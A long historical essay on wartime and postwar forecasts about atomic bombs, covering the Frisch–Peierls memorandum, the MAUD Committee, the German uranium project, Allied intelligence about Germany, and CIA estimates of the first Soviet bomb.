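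Several people had tried to get round this by mixing uranium with water to slow the neutrons further. Frisch and Peierls doubted that this would work, and calculated that a slow-neutron bomb would be ineffective even if it did. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach a uranium nucleus, so the bomb would release only about as much energy as ordinary explosives before it flew apart. In nearly pure uranium-235 the neutrons need no slowing, and the reaction grows about 25,000 times faster.

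The estimate took only a few lines. It depended on the fission cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a value of ten barns, in a unit named later. At that value, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before it split a nucleus. With 2.3 new neutrons from each fission, the critical radius came to 0.8 of that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

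The correct critical mass is 46 kilograms. The true fission cross section is about 1.2 barns, and Frisch and Peierls seem to have relied on a Paris measurement that counted all collisions, not only fissions. In their method the radius is inversely proportional to the cross section, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so overstating the cross section eightfold understates the mass more than five hundredfold. With the modern cross section, their method gives over 300 kilograms. Other errors raised their estimate. They ignored scattering, which makes it harder for neutrons to escape, and they assumed too low a density for the metal.

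*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the estimate of the critical mass far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. The mistake was probably lucky. Merle Tuve in Washington had already published a measurement that implied a cross section of only 0.4 barns. Mark Chadwick finds it strange that Frisch and Peierls missed it, since it appeared in a paper they knew. If they had used 0.4 barns in the same method, they would have calculated a critical mass of more than nine tons and might well have dropped the subject. Officials mostly hear from scientists whose calculations are encouraging, which is a reason to expect the first estimate that reaches a government to be too optimistic.

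### Mass multiplied by effort

The case for a bomb depended on separating uranium-235 as well as on a small critical mass. Frisch and Peierls proposed thermal diffusion in upright tubes about a metre and a half long, and estimated that 100,000 tubes would produce 100 grams a day. Such a plant would make their critical mass of 600 grams in six days, but would need 460 days to make 46 kilograms. To make 46 kilograms in six days, a government would need nearly 8 million tubes, or nearly 80 million if each tube worked only a tenth as well as they expected.

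Neither number was based on an experiment. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably. They still called it "certainly not prohibitive", although nothing in their calculation supported that claim.

### Acting without proof

They wrote a second, shorter paper for officials, arguing that Britain should start work at once. They had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but all the theory was in print, so a German physicist could have had it. Britain might not be able to find out, because a separation plant could be too small to attract attention.

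They suggested watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. They did not propose waiting for any of these signs. No shelter could protect people from the bomb on a large scale, so the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so Britain would be too late if it started only when it knew Germany had the weapon.

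This argument works even if Germany was probably doing nothing. Frisch and Peierls thought it quite possible that nobody there had seen the point of separating the isotopes, which is why they asked for strict secrecy. The argument also did not assume that Britain would use the bomb. Frisch and Peierls warned that the radioactivity would kill many civilians and might make the bomb unsuitable as a British weapon, but they wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

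The argument's weakness is that it would justify starting work on any terrible weapon that a rival might conceivably build. It shows that waiting for proof is a mistake, but not how much to spend in the meantime. Their estimate that a response would take several months also weakened their case for urgency, since a short response time leaves room to wait. The response actually took years, so the case for starting early was stronger than they knew.

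Their most useful request was the more modest one that the government at least separate a small amount of uranium. They said this would settle the critical size, which they named as the only real uncertainty. Other experiments could test the theory in the meantime. The request was a well-designed hedge because it would answer the question on which the larger decision depended.

### What the MAUD Committee tested

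Mark Oliphant, who ran the physics department in Birmingham, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser on air warfare. In 1939 Tizard had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1, but a committee of physicists still met to consider the memorandum on 10 April 1940. The chairman, George Thomson, had recently failed to get a chain reaction in natural uranium and had decided it was not worth pursuing. The group took the name MAUD Committee from a telegram in which Niels Bohr mentioned his housekeeper, Maud Ray, whose name the British mistook for a code.

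James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron in 1932, saw that the assumed cross section was much larger than Tuve's measurement. He also suspected that Tuve's figure was too small, because it was well below the physical size of the nucleus, so he arranged to measure the cross section at Liverpool. No pure uranium-235 was available, but experimenters could use natural uranium if they kept the neutrons below the energy needed to split uranium-238. Frisch had already obtained 2.3 barns this way in Birmingham, and Liverpool found between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on the energy. These values were still somewhat high, but far more accurate than the assumed 10. From them the committee calculated a most likely critical mass of 9 kilograms and a pessimistic one of 43, which is very close to the true value.

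At Oxford, Franz Simon's team studied gaseous diffusion by pushing carbon dioxide and water vapour through copper gauze, in place of the only suitable uranium gas, which was scarce and corrosive. In December 1940, Simon used these experiments and a paper design to estimate what it would take to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. The plant would have 18,000 separation units on 40 acres, employ 1,200 people, cost about £4 million and take 12 to 18 months to build.

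The committee also had to consider whether a nuclear explosion would do much damage. The American chemist George Kistiakowsky argued that it would do very little, because most of the energy would heat the surrounding air. Peierls and others answered him with calculations of how the blast would travel, and in June 1941 the physicist Geoffrey Taylor wrote a paper on the blast wave from a very intense explosion.

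This work cost little. Government contracts with the four main universities came to about £12,000 after increases, and an order for uranium gas added £5,000. The total was about $68,000, not far from the $46,000 that the US government had granted for the graphite and chain-reaction work by late 1940. The full British cost was higher because the universities paid many of the salaries, but the British got their answer because they had asked how large a bomb would be, not because they outspent the Americans.

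### The report of July 1941

In the *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces in part, the members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought that a bomb with 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a £5 million plant could make enough for three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, the country's largest chemical company, estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose.

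The committee acknowledged that the main technical risk was that nobody could test the principle on a small scale. Even one critical mass would take a great deal of time and money to produce. But the committee said the government would not need to spend really large sums until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant. Planning the factory and training supervisors had to begin immediately, because any considerable delay would delay the weapon by the same amount.

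Patrick Blackett, a physicist on the committee, doubted that Britain could produce a bomb by 1943 and wanted to take the project to the Americans. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, told Churchill that the people doing the work put the odds of success within two years at ten to one in favour. Cherwell himself put the odds no higher than even, but he was certain that Britain had to go ahead because it could not risk letting Germany build a bomb first. Churchill gave his approval at the end of August. In November the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, which turned out to be right.

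Cherwell was much less confident than the scientists but could still agree with them, because the decision did not depend on the exact odds. The committee had also argued that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon.

The committee was less perceptive about plutonium. In December 1940 two of its physicists, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather at Cambridge, wrote that plutonium, then known as element 94, might make a "super-explosive" with a smaller critical size than uranium-235. The committee supported further research on it but judged that heavy water, which the Cambridge team was using to study reactors, had no immediate military value. Yet a heavy-water reactor could have made plutonium, which proved the cheaper route to a bomb.

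### The estimates against the outcome

Ord compared the committee's estimates with what happened in the United States. He gives the forecast as 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and an energy of 3.6 thousand tons of TNT, while the main text of the committee's report gives 25 pounds and a destructive effect of 1,800 tons. The second difference may be because total energy and destructive effect are different measures.

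| | Forecast in 1941 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 10 kg of uranium-235 | 64 kg, enriched to 80% | 5 to 6 times more |
| Explosive energy | 3.6 kilotons | about 13 kilotons | about 4 times more |
| Separation plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | over 40 times more |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 times more |
| First bomb | material by the end of 1943 | August 1945 | about 19 months later |

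The physics predictions were the most accurate. The first uranium bomb, Little Boy, contained more than twice the critical mass for its design, so a bomb with much less uranium would also have worked. Little Boy was bigger than the committee had planned and produced a bigger explosion, but Ord notes that the forecast of energy per kilogram was very close. Frisch and Peierls's energy estimate was also fairly accurate. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) puts it at about 10 kilotons for a sphere weighing less than 5 kilograms.

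The cost estimates were much worse, and they show the multiplication at work. The committee's plant was to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, or 365 a year. At the end of the war the American plants produced enough for one Little Boy every two months, which comes to roughly 300 kilograms a year. The output was therefore similar, and the plants cost over 40 times as much. But each bomb also took about five times as much uranium as the committee expected, so the same plants yielded one bomb every two months and not three a month. The capital cost for each bomb a month was thus about 260 times the forecast. (Ord has the committee expecting only ten bombs a year, which would make this error smaller.)

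The operating costs show the same pattern. The estimate of uranium per bomb was off by a factor of five or six, and the estimate of cost per kilogram by a factor of about thirteen. Multiplied together, these errors give Ord's factor of 70. His figure is rough because it divides all operating costs through 1945 among about three bombs, and some of that money must have gone on getting new plants to run properly.

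The forecast date looks better after allowing for the late start. The committee allowed two and a half years from July 1941, and the Americans needed just under three from their full commitment in September 1942. But they came close to the British schedule by building several kinds of plant at once and spending over 40 times what British scientists had proposed. Britain could not have kept to the schedule on the proposed budget.

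### Would the right number have stopped the project?

An accurate cost estimate in July 1941 would probably have turned British officials against building a bomb plant in Britain sooner. The committee called £5 million a very large expenditure, and the American plants cost over £200 million at the wartime exchange rate. When British officials later considered building a bomb alone, they found the cost staggering and saw that the work would disrupt other war projects and probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe.

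The American case is less clear. The research that Roosevelt approved in October 1941 was worth doing even if the likely price of a bomb was a billion dollars. When Bush asked for full production a year later, he was already requesting twenty times the British price of a plant, and the government kept paying as the cost rose well beyond that. But by then the United States was at war and the project had hundreds of scientists and its own general. If Bush had given Roosevelt a price of nearly two billion dollars in October 1941, officials might well have preferred aircraft and radar, which were certain to be useful. A correct estimate would most plausibly have slowed the start of the American project rather than prevented a bomb.

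The British estimate made the bomb look practical because it showed that the explosive would weigh kilograms rather than tons, so an aircraft could carry it. Later corrections didn't change this conclusion, which held at both 9 kilograms and 43. The cost estimate was wrong by far more, but cost mainly affected which country could afford the bomb.

### The offer of a joint project

On 11 October 1941, two days after Bush had told him about the British findings, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Britain was ahead at the time. Its scientists had worked out a design, and that autumn James Chadwick told two American visitors that pure uranium-235, if anyone could make it, had a 99% chance of exploding. Churchill did not answer until December, and then promised cooperation only in general terms. British officials cited doubts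 about American security as one reason for caution, although a Soviet spy in London had already passed on a summary of the British report.

Britain's coolness toward a merger was understandable, because the United States was not yet at war and Britain expected to need its own bomb after the war, which gave it reason to keep control of the project. The low cost estimate of £5 million probably contributed too, since Britain could imagine building the plant itself at that price, and a merger looked like giving away a lead. If the plant cost £200 million, Britain needed a partner, and the best time to find one was while the Americans still wanted British help.

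That time was short, because Britain's advantage was knowledge, and it had already given the Americans the most valuable part. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was losing its value and urged a merger while Britain still had something to contribute. But by then the Americans had put the Army in charge and needed a partner much less. That December Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in California sent Liverpool a sample of enriched uranium, which according to Mark Chadwick left just in time. Washington soon restricted what it shared, including information on fast-neutron reactions, the subject Frisch and Peierls had opened up.

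Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation at Quebec in August 1943. The British learned only then about Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where hundreds of scientists were already designing the bomb. About 25 British scientists began to join them in December. Roosevelt had offered to discuss a joint project two years earlier, but Britain was now supplying a small team to an American one.

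## Germany, 1939–1945: a programme kept small and a race the Allies believed in

More than a year before Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation at Quebec, Germany, the country they both feared, had decided not to build a bomb. German officials had considered the same questions as the Allies about size, cost and dates, and had concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war.

### The army's project

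In April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive, and two physicists in Göttingen alerted the research ministry. Abraham Esau, who oversaw physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting of experts that month. Popp and de Klerk (2023) report in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that he also arranged a ban on uranium exports, which probably prompted the warning in Einstein's letter.

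Shortly before the invasion of Poland, the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, took over the work. In September it brought in Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist left in Germany. Erich Bagge, a physicist who helped set up the project, recalled that its purpose was to find out whether nuclear energy was feasible. This was a good reason for a hedge, because a firm no would be as useful as a yes. It would mean that the enemy could not have nuclear energy either.

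Heisenberg reported in December 1939 that almost pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far more powerful than any known, but that separating it would take an enormous effort and might be impossible. The project therefore concentrated on reactors, which could run on natural uranium. In the summer of 1940 Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker saw that a reactor would also produce a new explosive element, and an American article soon showed that the element to use was element 94, plutonium. The Germans did no work on it. Making even a trace required a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and Germany had no suitable one until late 1944.

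Fewer than a hundred people worked on the project, at 22 institutes in 12 cities. It cost about 10 million marks over the whole war. Germany spent 200 times as much on the V-2 rocket.

### The decision of 1942

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the Ordnance Office came under pressure to concentrate on weapons that would produce results within nine months, which a uranium bomb obviously would not. The office's February 1942 review drew on some 135 secret reports. Its introduction praised element 94 as an explosive, but its technical chapters covered no work on it or on how a bomb would explode. The reviewers put an explosive last among the tasks to follow a working reactor and wrote that they could not yet judge its prospects. The army then handed the project back to the Research Council. Emil Leeb, the head of the Ordnance Office, later wrote that, given the research resources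 available, his staff had not expected anyone to use an atomic bomb during the war.

Some officers were still interested, so in June 1942 Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met the scientists and several generals. The scientists thought a bomb was at least three or four years away. Speer concluded that it would come too late for the war, and he needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. He offered support for a small reactor. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites his memoirs for the claim that he started the V-2 programme only after this meeting convinced him that pursuing a bomb was futile. The V-2 programme used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, and a third of them died.

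Speer was right about how long Germany would need. The Americans took 34 months from full commitment to first test. At that pace, a German project that began in June 1942 would have tested a bomb in April 1945, a few weeks before the surrender. Germany would have had to keep up that pace under bombing, with an economy less than half the size of America's. Popp and his co-authors think a uranium bomb was out of reach whenever Germany started. They think Germany had a very small chance of having a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944, but only if it had begun a determined project by about the middle of 1940. Germany had just beaten France at that point, and it saw no need for a new weapon until it was too late to build one.

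Germany's judgement of its enemies was much worse. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) reports that Heisenberg believed a wartime bomb was probably beyond the Allies too. When Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how long the Americans would need, he was given an estimate of 1944. That answer should have alarmed him, but German intelligence apparently never noticed the vast American plants or tried to find out about them. Germany escaped the consequences only because it surrendered three months before Hiroshima.

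### Graphite, plates and cubes

The project also made technical mistakes, which are easy to confuse with its judgement about dates. The best known concerns graphite. Walther Bothe and a colleague in Heidelberg measured the purest graphite they could get and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the army relied on heavy water. Ord counts this as a wrong measurement, but Popp and colleagues now say it was correct for German graphite, which contained more impurities than the American kind. The army drew the wrong conclusion from it. Its reviewers wrote that making purer carbon was practically impossible, but according to 1947 letters between Heisenberg and the Siemens company, it would not have been a problem. Szilard's secrecy about Fermi's measurement mattered because a published American figure would have shown the Germans that better graphite existed.

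The reactors were also poorly laid out. Neutrons should leave the uranium quickly, slow down in the moderator and only then meet uranium again. This works best when the uranium is in separate lumps spaced through the moderator, as Szilard had recognised in July 1939. Heisenberg used flat plates for most of the war because they were easier to calculate, although Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who administered the project, got better results with cubes.

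Harteck tried a cheaper moderator in the spring of 1940. He borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide and asked his colleagues for all their uranium. A modern calculation suggests that he needed between 12 and 20 tonnes of uranium oxide for a chain reaction. Heisenberg and Diebner gave him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. After the conquest of Belgium that May, Germany shipped home 370 tonnes of uranium oxide but gave none of it to the researchers.

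These errors delayed the programme by perhaps two years, but they do not explain the decision of 1942. That spring an experiment in Leipzig produced slightly more neutrons than its source supplied, and Fermi's team reached the same stage at about the same time. A working reactor might still have changed the politics, since Milch later remembered the scientists' presentations as unconvincing. But even with a better reactor, Speer would have faced the same timetable in June 1942.

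### What Heisenberg knew and wanted

After the war the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England, and secretly recorded them. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg guessed that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities. He then tried to work out the critical mass and got it badly wrong. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos, concludes from the recordings that Heisenberg never worked on a bomb, because he would have had to do that calculation first. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), Bethe writes that the Germans wanted to produce electric power. The recordings also suggest that the scientists knew little about the Allied project, though *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) points out that not all of them joined in the conversation and that the German groups had shared little of what they knew with one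 another.

Historians disagree about why nobody did the calculation. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk portrayed Heisenberg as having secretly kept the bomb from Hitler. Heisenberg wrote to him that he did not want readers to think he had resisted Hitler, but Jungk published only the complimentary part of the letter. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him, rejects both sabotage and incompetence as explanations. He argues that Heisenberg honestly judged a bomb to be too slow and costly, and was relieved to be spared a moral choice. The historian Mark Walker thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, and that whether they "tried" to build a bomb depends on what the word means.

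Popp and de Klerk go furthest, inferring a deliberate strategy of delay that the Ordnance Office partly shared. They list a dozen oddities, including that Harteck was refused uranium and that Heisenberg turned down Speer's offer to build cyclotrons, and say it cannot be coincidence that all of them slowed the work. They also quote Heisenberg's later statement that his circle wanted to get on with the reactor and avoid any commitment to a bomb.

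This inference is weak, because the American programme under Briggs had many of the same oddities, and nobody concludes that he was trying to prevent a bomb. Heisenberg's statements date from after the war, when he had good reason to make them. The German scientists also had a simpler motive, which was fear of promising a bomb and failing to deliver it. Esau warned them that if they talked too much about a bomb they would spend two years behind barbed wire, and would be lost if they then had nothing to show. They had much more to fear from failure than Briggs, who had feared an inquiry by Congress.

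Whatever Heisenberg wanted, Speer got the same advice: a bomb was possible in principle but not in this war.

### Why the Allies assumed a German lead

Germany looked formidable from outside. Its chemists had discovered fission, Heisenberg had stayed, and its armies had captured the Belgian uranium and the only large heavy-water plant in the world, in Norway. It had set up the world's first military office for nuclear energy. The refugee physicists in America knew their former colleagues well and assumed that those colleagues had seen the same possibilities.

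Eugene Wigner warned that the Germans could build a 100-megawatt reactor and have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. His estimate can be checked against the later American experience, which he could not have known about. Such a reactor would produce enough plutonium for one bomb in about 80 days, so six bombs would take 480 days. To meet Wigner's date, it would have had to reach full power by early September 1941. The Americans needed 19 months from acquiring land at Hanford, their plutonium site, to starting the first reactor there. At that speed, the Germans would have had to begin in February 1940, before anyone had recognised plutonium as an explosive.

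The one direct contact between the two sides added to Allied fears of a German bomb. Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. He told Gottstein much later that he had wanted to ask whether physicists everywhere might refrain from building the bomb, but that he spoke in hints for fear of the Gestapo. Bohr broke off the conversation and suspected that Heisenberg wanted to recruit him. Bethe recalls, in a passage quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, that when Bohr reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943, he told Oppenheimer that Heisenberg had talked about an atomic bomb, and he redrew from memory a sketch Heisenberg had shown him. By then the news was more than two years old, and the German government had since decided against a bomb.

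Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States, which had started their programmes largely from fear of Germany, hardly spied on the German one until after the Normandy landings. Some of the best evidence was in German journals, which published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Many were by physicists whom any bomb project would have needed, and whose American counterparts had stopped appearing in the journals. Rudolf Peierls followed the German journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. The Soviets reached the same view from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published in 1943.

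German scientific papers could be deliberately misleading. Klaus Fuchs, who examined a German paper on isotope separation for the British in about late 1941, thought it had little practical value but warned that it might be meant to deceive. In March 1944 Oppenheimer gave much the same warning about a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point. Both were right to be careful, but the Allies could have used spies to test these suspicions and mostly did not.

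### The attacks on heavy water

The Allies put far more effort into denying Germany heavy water. After Speer's meeting, Norwegian commandos blew up the production cells in February 1943, American bombers hit the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock.

Ord considers it unclear whether enough heavy water reached Germany for a plutonium programme. The production figures suggest the supply would have been far too small even without the attacks. The plant initially made 10 kilograms a month, and a process Harteck developed eventually raised this to 180. The first American heavy-water reactor used about 6,300 kilograms, or 35 months of output at the higher rate. It ran at 300 kilowatts, and at that power it would have taken about 70 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Better cooling would have allowed more power, but Germany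 would still have needed several new plants to produce bombs in time.

The attacks therefore probably delayed a research reactor. The Germans added to the delay by dividing their heavy water among competing groups. Karl Wirtz, one of their physicists, thought they could have achieved a chain reaction by pooling all their heavy water and uranium.

The sabotage was still sensible as insurance, because the Allies did not know what Speer had decided. Sabotage took effect within hours, whereas an American bomb took years. Oddly, the Allies made great efforts to cripple the German programme without making similar efforts to find out how big it was.

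### Alsos, and why the work went on

Alsos, the American unit that finally investigated the German programme, began in Italy and followed the armies across Europe after the Normandy landings. Its scientific head was the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit. In November 1944 he read von Weizsäcker's papers in newly captured Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. On 23 April 1945 an American team reached Haigerloch in southern Germany and found Heisenberg's last reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. Alsos collected about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb.

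In the autumn of 1944, before the Allies reached Haigerloch, a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, that there was no German bomb to deter. Rotblat resigned, the only scientist to do so. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, officials threatened to deport him if he gave his reasons, in case others followed.

The others had a plausible reason to stay, since the war with Japan was still going on. But the project had also gathered momentum. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that the government had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. This was no argument for using the bomb, because the money could not be recovered either way. The organisation of the project also discouraged second thoughts. The scientists were the people most likely to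 ask whether its original purpose still held, but in 1941, after Roosevelt had reserved policy for a small committee, Bush had told them not to discuss or suggest policy at all.

### Was there a race?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the Manhattan Project was a sprint based on a mistake. (A sprint is a very large, urgent, state-backed project to reach a capability within a few years.) Scientists such as Szilard pressed for the bomb because they believed they were racing Hitler. But Germany had chosen not to race, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. Belfield thinks the project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of GDP a year on them. He adds that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because it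 spied on the American project. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, international control might have had a better chance. Belfield sees the same error in the American fear of a missile gap in the 1950s, and worries that AI researchers will repeat it.

The dates support him on one point, that good intelligence in the summer of 1942 would have reached Roosevelt before his largest decision. When Speer made his own decision that June, the United States had spent less than 1% of the bomb's eventual cost and was still three months from full commitment. Roosevelt might have gone ahead anyway, because he was also at war with Japan, and the British had already argued that no country would want to be without such a weapon.

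A ten-year delay is harder to defend. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost about $460 million up to the end of 1945, a quarter of the cost of the whole programme, and a government worried about the Soviet Union could have afforded that in peacetime. Reactors built for power or submarines would also have made plutonium. A delay of five years seems at least as likely as ten, and would have put the bomb in 1950, when Stalin was still in power.

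Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right on the evidence they had. Germany had started first, with an army project that included Heisenberg. Even with the German documents available, Popp and colleagues cannot entirely rule out that a German project begun in mid-1940 could have produced a few plutonium bombs, so it was reasonable to fear such a project in 1940.

Underestimating the German programme could also have been disastrous. The Manhattan Project cost nine days of American war spending. Even if the chance of a German bomb was only 2%, the project was worth the money as insurance if a Nazi monopoly would have done more harm than losing 450 days of such spending, which it surely would have. This calculation assumes that an American bomb would have removed the danger, but it could only have deterred Germany from using its own. It also counts only money, so it doesn't answer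 Belfield's main concern, which is the danger of living with nuclear weapons sooner. Still, it is hard to see how Roosevelt could have given that danger more weight in 1941 than the threat from Hitler.

Neither reply justifies the failure to look again. The case for assuming a German bomb had depended partly on Frisch and Peierls's belief that a separation plant might be too small to notice, but the Americans learned otherwise when they built one. Oak Ridge, their uranium site, came to use nearly 1% of the country's electricity, and the construction camp at Hanford held 45,000 people. A German plant of that size would have been very hard to hide from Allied aircraft. Groves worried that the Germans might speed up plutonium production by using forced labour and ignoring safety. A small plant run that way could have escaped notice, but that was a reason to send agents in 1943, when their findings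 could still have affected most of the spending.

Nobody had set a trigger, an observable event chosen in advance that would prompt a specified action. In 1942 the government could have decided to review the project's purpose if no sign of a large German plant appeared within a year. Because it had no such rule, the news from Strasbourg in November 1944 led to no formal review.

By then a review would probably not have stopped the work, because most of the money had been spent and a weapon that might end the war with Japan was months away. But the government could have finished the bomb and still reconsidered how to use it and what to tell the Soviet Union, now that there was no German bomb to deter. Bohr had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to inform the Soviets before using it, and Churchill had rejected the idea. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others on the project petitioned President Truman not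 to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on fully stated terms, and to consider the arms race that might follow. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

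## American estimates of Soviet weapons, 1945–1961: one too slow, one too fast

The petitioners' warning about an arms race raised the question of how long the American monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated that a country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years, while General Groves spoke of as many as twenty. American intelligence had judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb test, but it took place on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. By 1960 the American government had made the opposite mistake. It expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles within about a year, but they turned out to have four.

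### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

The official forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them through declassified documents.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
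| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The last of these went out five days before the test. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". The Soviets tested one about ten months before that date, so the analysts' range was too narrow as well as too late. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with the estimate, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American bomb programme. The British expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

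The analysts had little direct evidence, because Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on the subject and the secret police ran the sites. They therefore based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, the stage Fermi had reached in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to go from that stage to a test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the absolute lower limit.

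Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide because the Soviets had spies and captured German scientists, and knew that a bomb would work. This seems to blame the wrong part of the method. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later, almost exactly the interval in the American program. The analysts had a good estimate of the interval but counted it from a date six months too late. They made a larger error afterwards, when they moved the likely test date to 1953 because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium.

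### Uranium and calcium

The uranium argument had some merit. The United States and Britain had gained control of most of the world's rich ore, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. They also restricted exports of equipment that a uranium plant might need. But the analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about.

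Better evidence came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. A source there reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for shipment to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use calcium to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much calcium of that purity. In 1947 the source produced shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German physicist had already reported seeing uranium production.

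The CIA's analysts calculated that the calcium could be used to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and that the Soviets appeared to be building two large plutonium reactors. They set these findings aside because, according to the prewar figures, the Soviets did not have enough ore for such a project.

Even the prewar figures don't support the late date. The analysts believed the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 440 tons of uranium. Ord estimates that the entire American plutonium programme, which produced several bombs, used about 500 tonnes. A shortage of ore would have limited how many bombs the Soviets could make, but it was a weak reason to expect the first one late. By July 1949 the estimate of Soviet stocks had risen to at least 1,325 tons of oxide, but the forecast dates had not changed.

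In a note attached to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that the forecasts assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, because military planners used the forecasts and preferred to be safe. His colleagues had proof of a large heavy-water programme, which could not produce a bomb before mid-1951, but had not heard even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite. Arneson warned that they could not rule out a graphite reactor. The Soviets had built one, and it made the plutonium for their first bomb.

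Steury suggests that the analysts, many of whom had come from the Manhattan Project, trusted scientific data more than agents' reports. The office was also busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it produced from 1946 to 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. It also gave no weight to Soviet espionage. As late as July 1950, the CIA did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project, although Klaus Fuchs had confessed that January to spying for them.

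### How Moscow judged the Americans

Soviet officials also had to estimate American progress, and they had much better sources. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and found none. That April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb. The silence alone was ambiguous, since many physicists had moved to radar work, but by then spies were reporting the same thing.

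Stalin's government responded by reviving nuclear research in 1943 as a hedge, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. It had given the research lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941. That March, its spies supplied two facts that saved it years of work. The first was that the Americans and British were using natural uranium in their reactors. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors that mix uranium evenly with the moderator. They had correctly calculated that these need enriched uranium, so they had stopped pursuing reactors. When they learned that natural uranium could be used, they thought almost at once of placing it in separate lumps within the moderator. The second fact was that such a reactor would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb.

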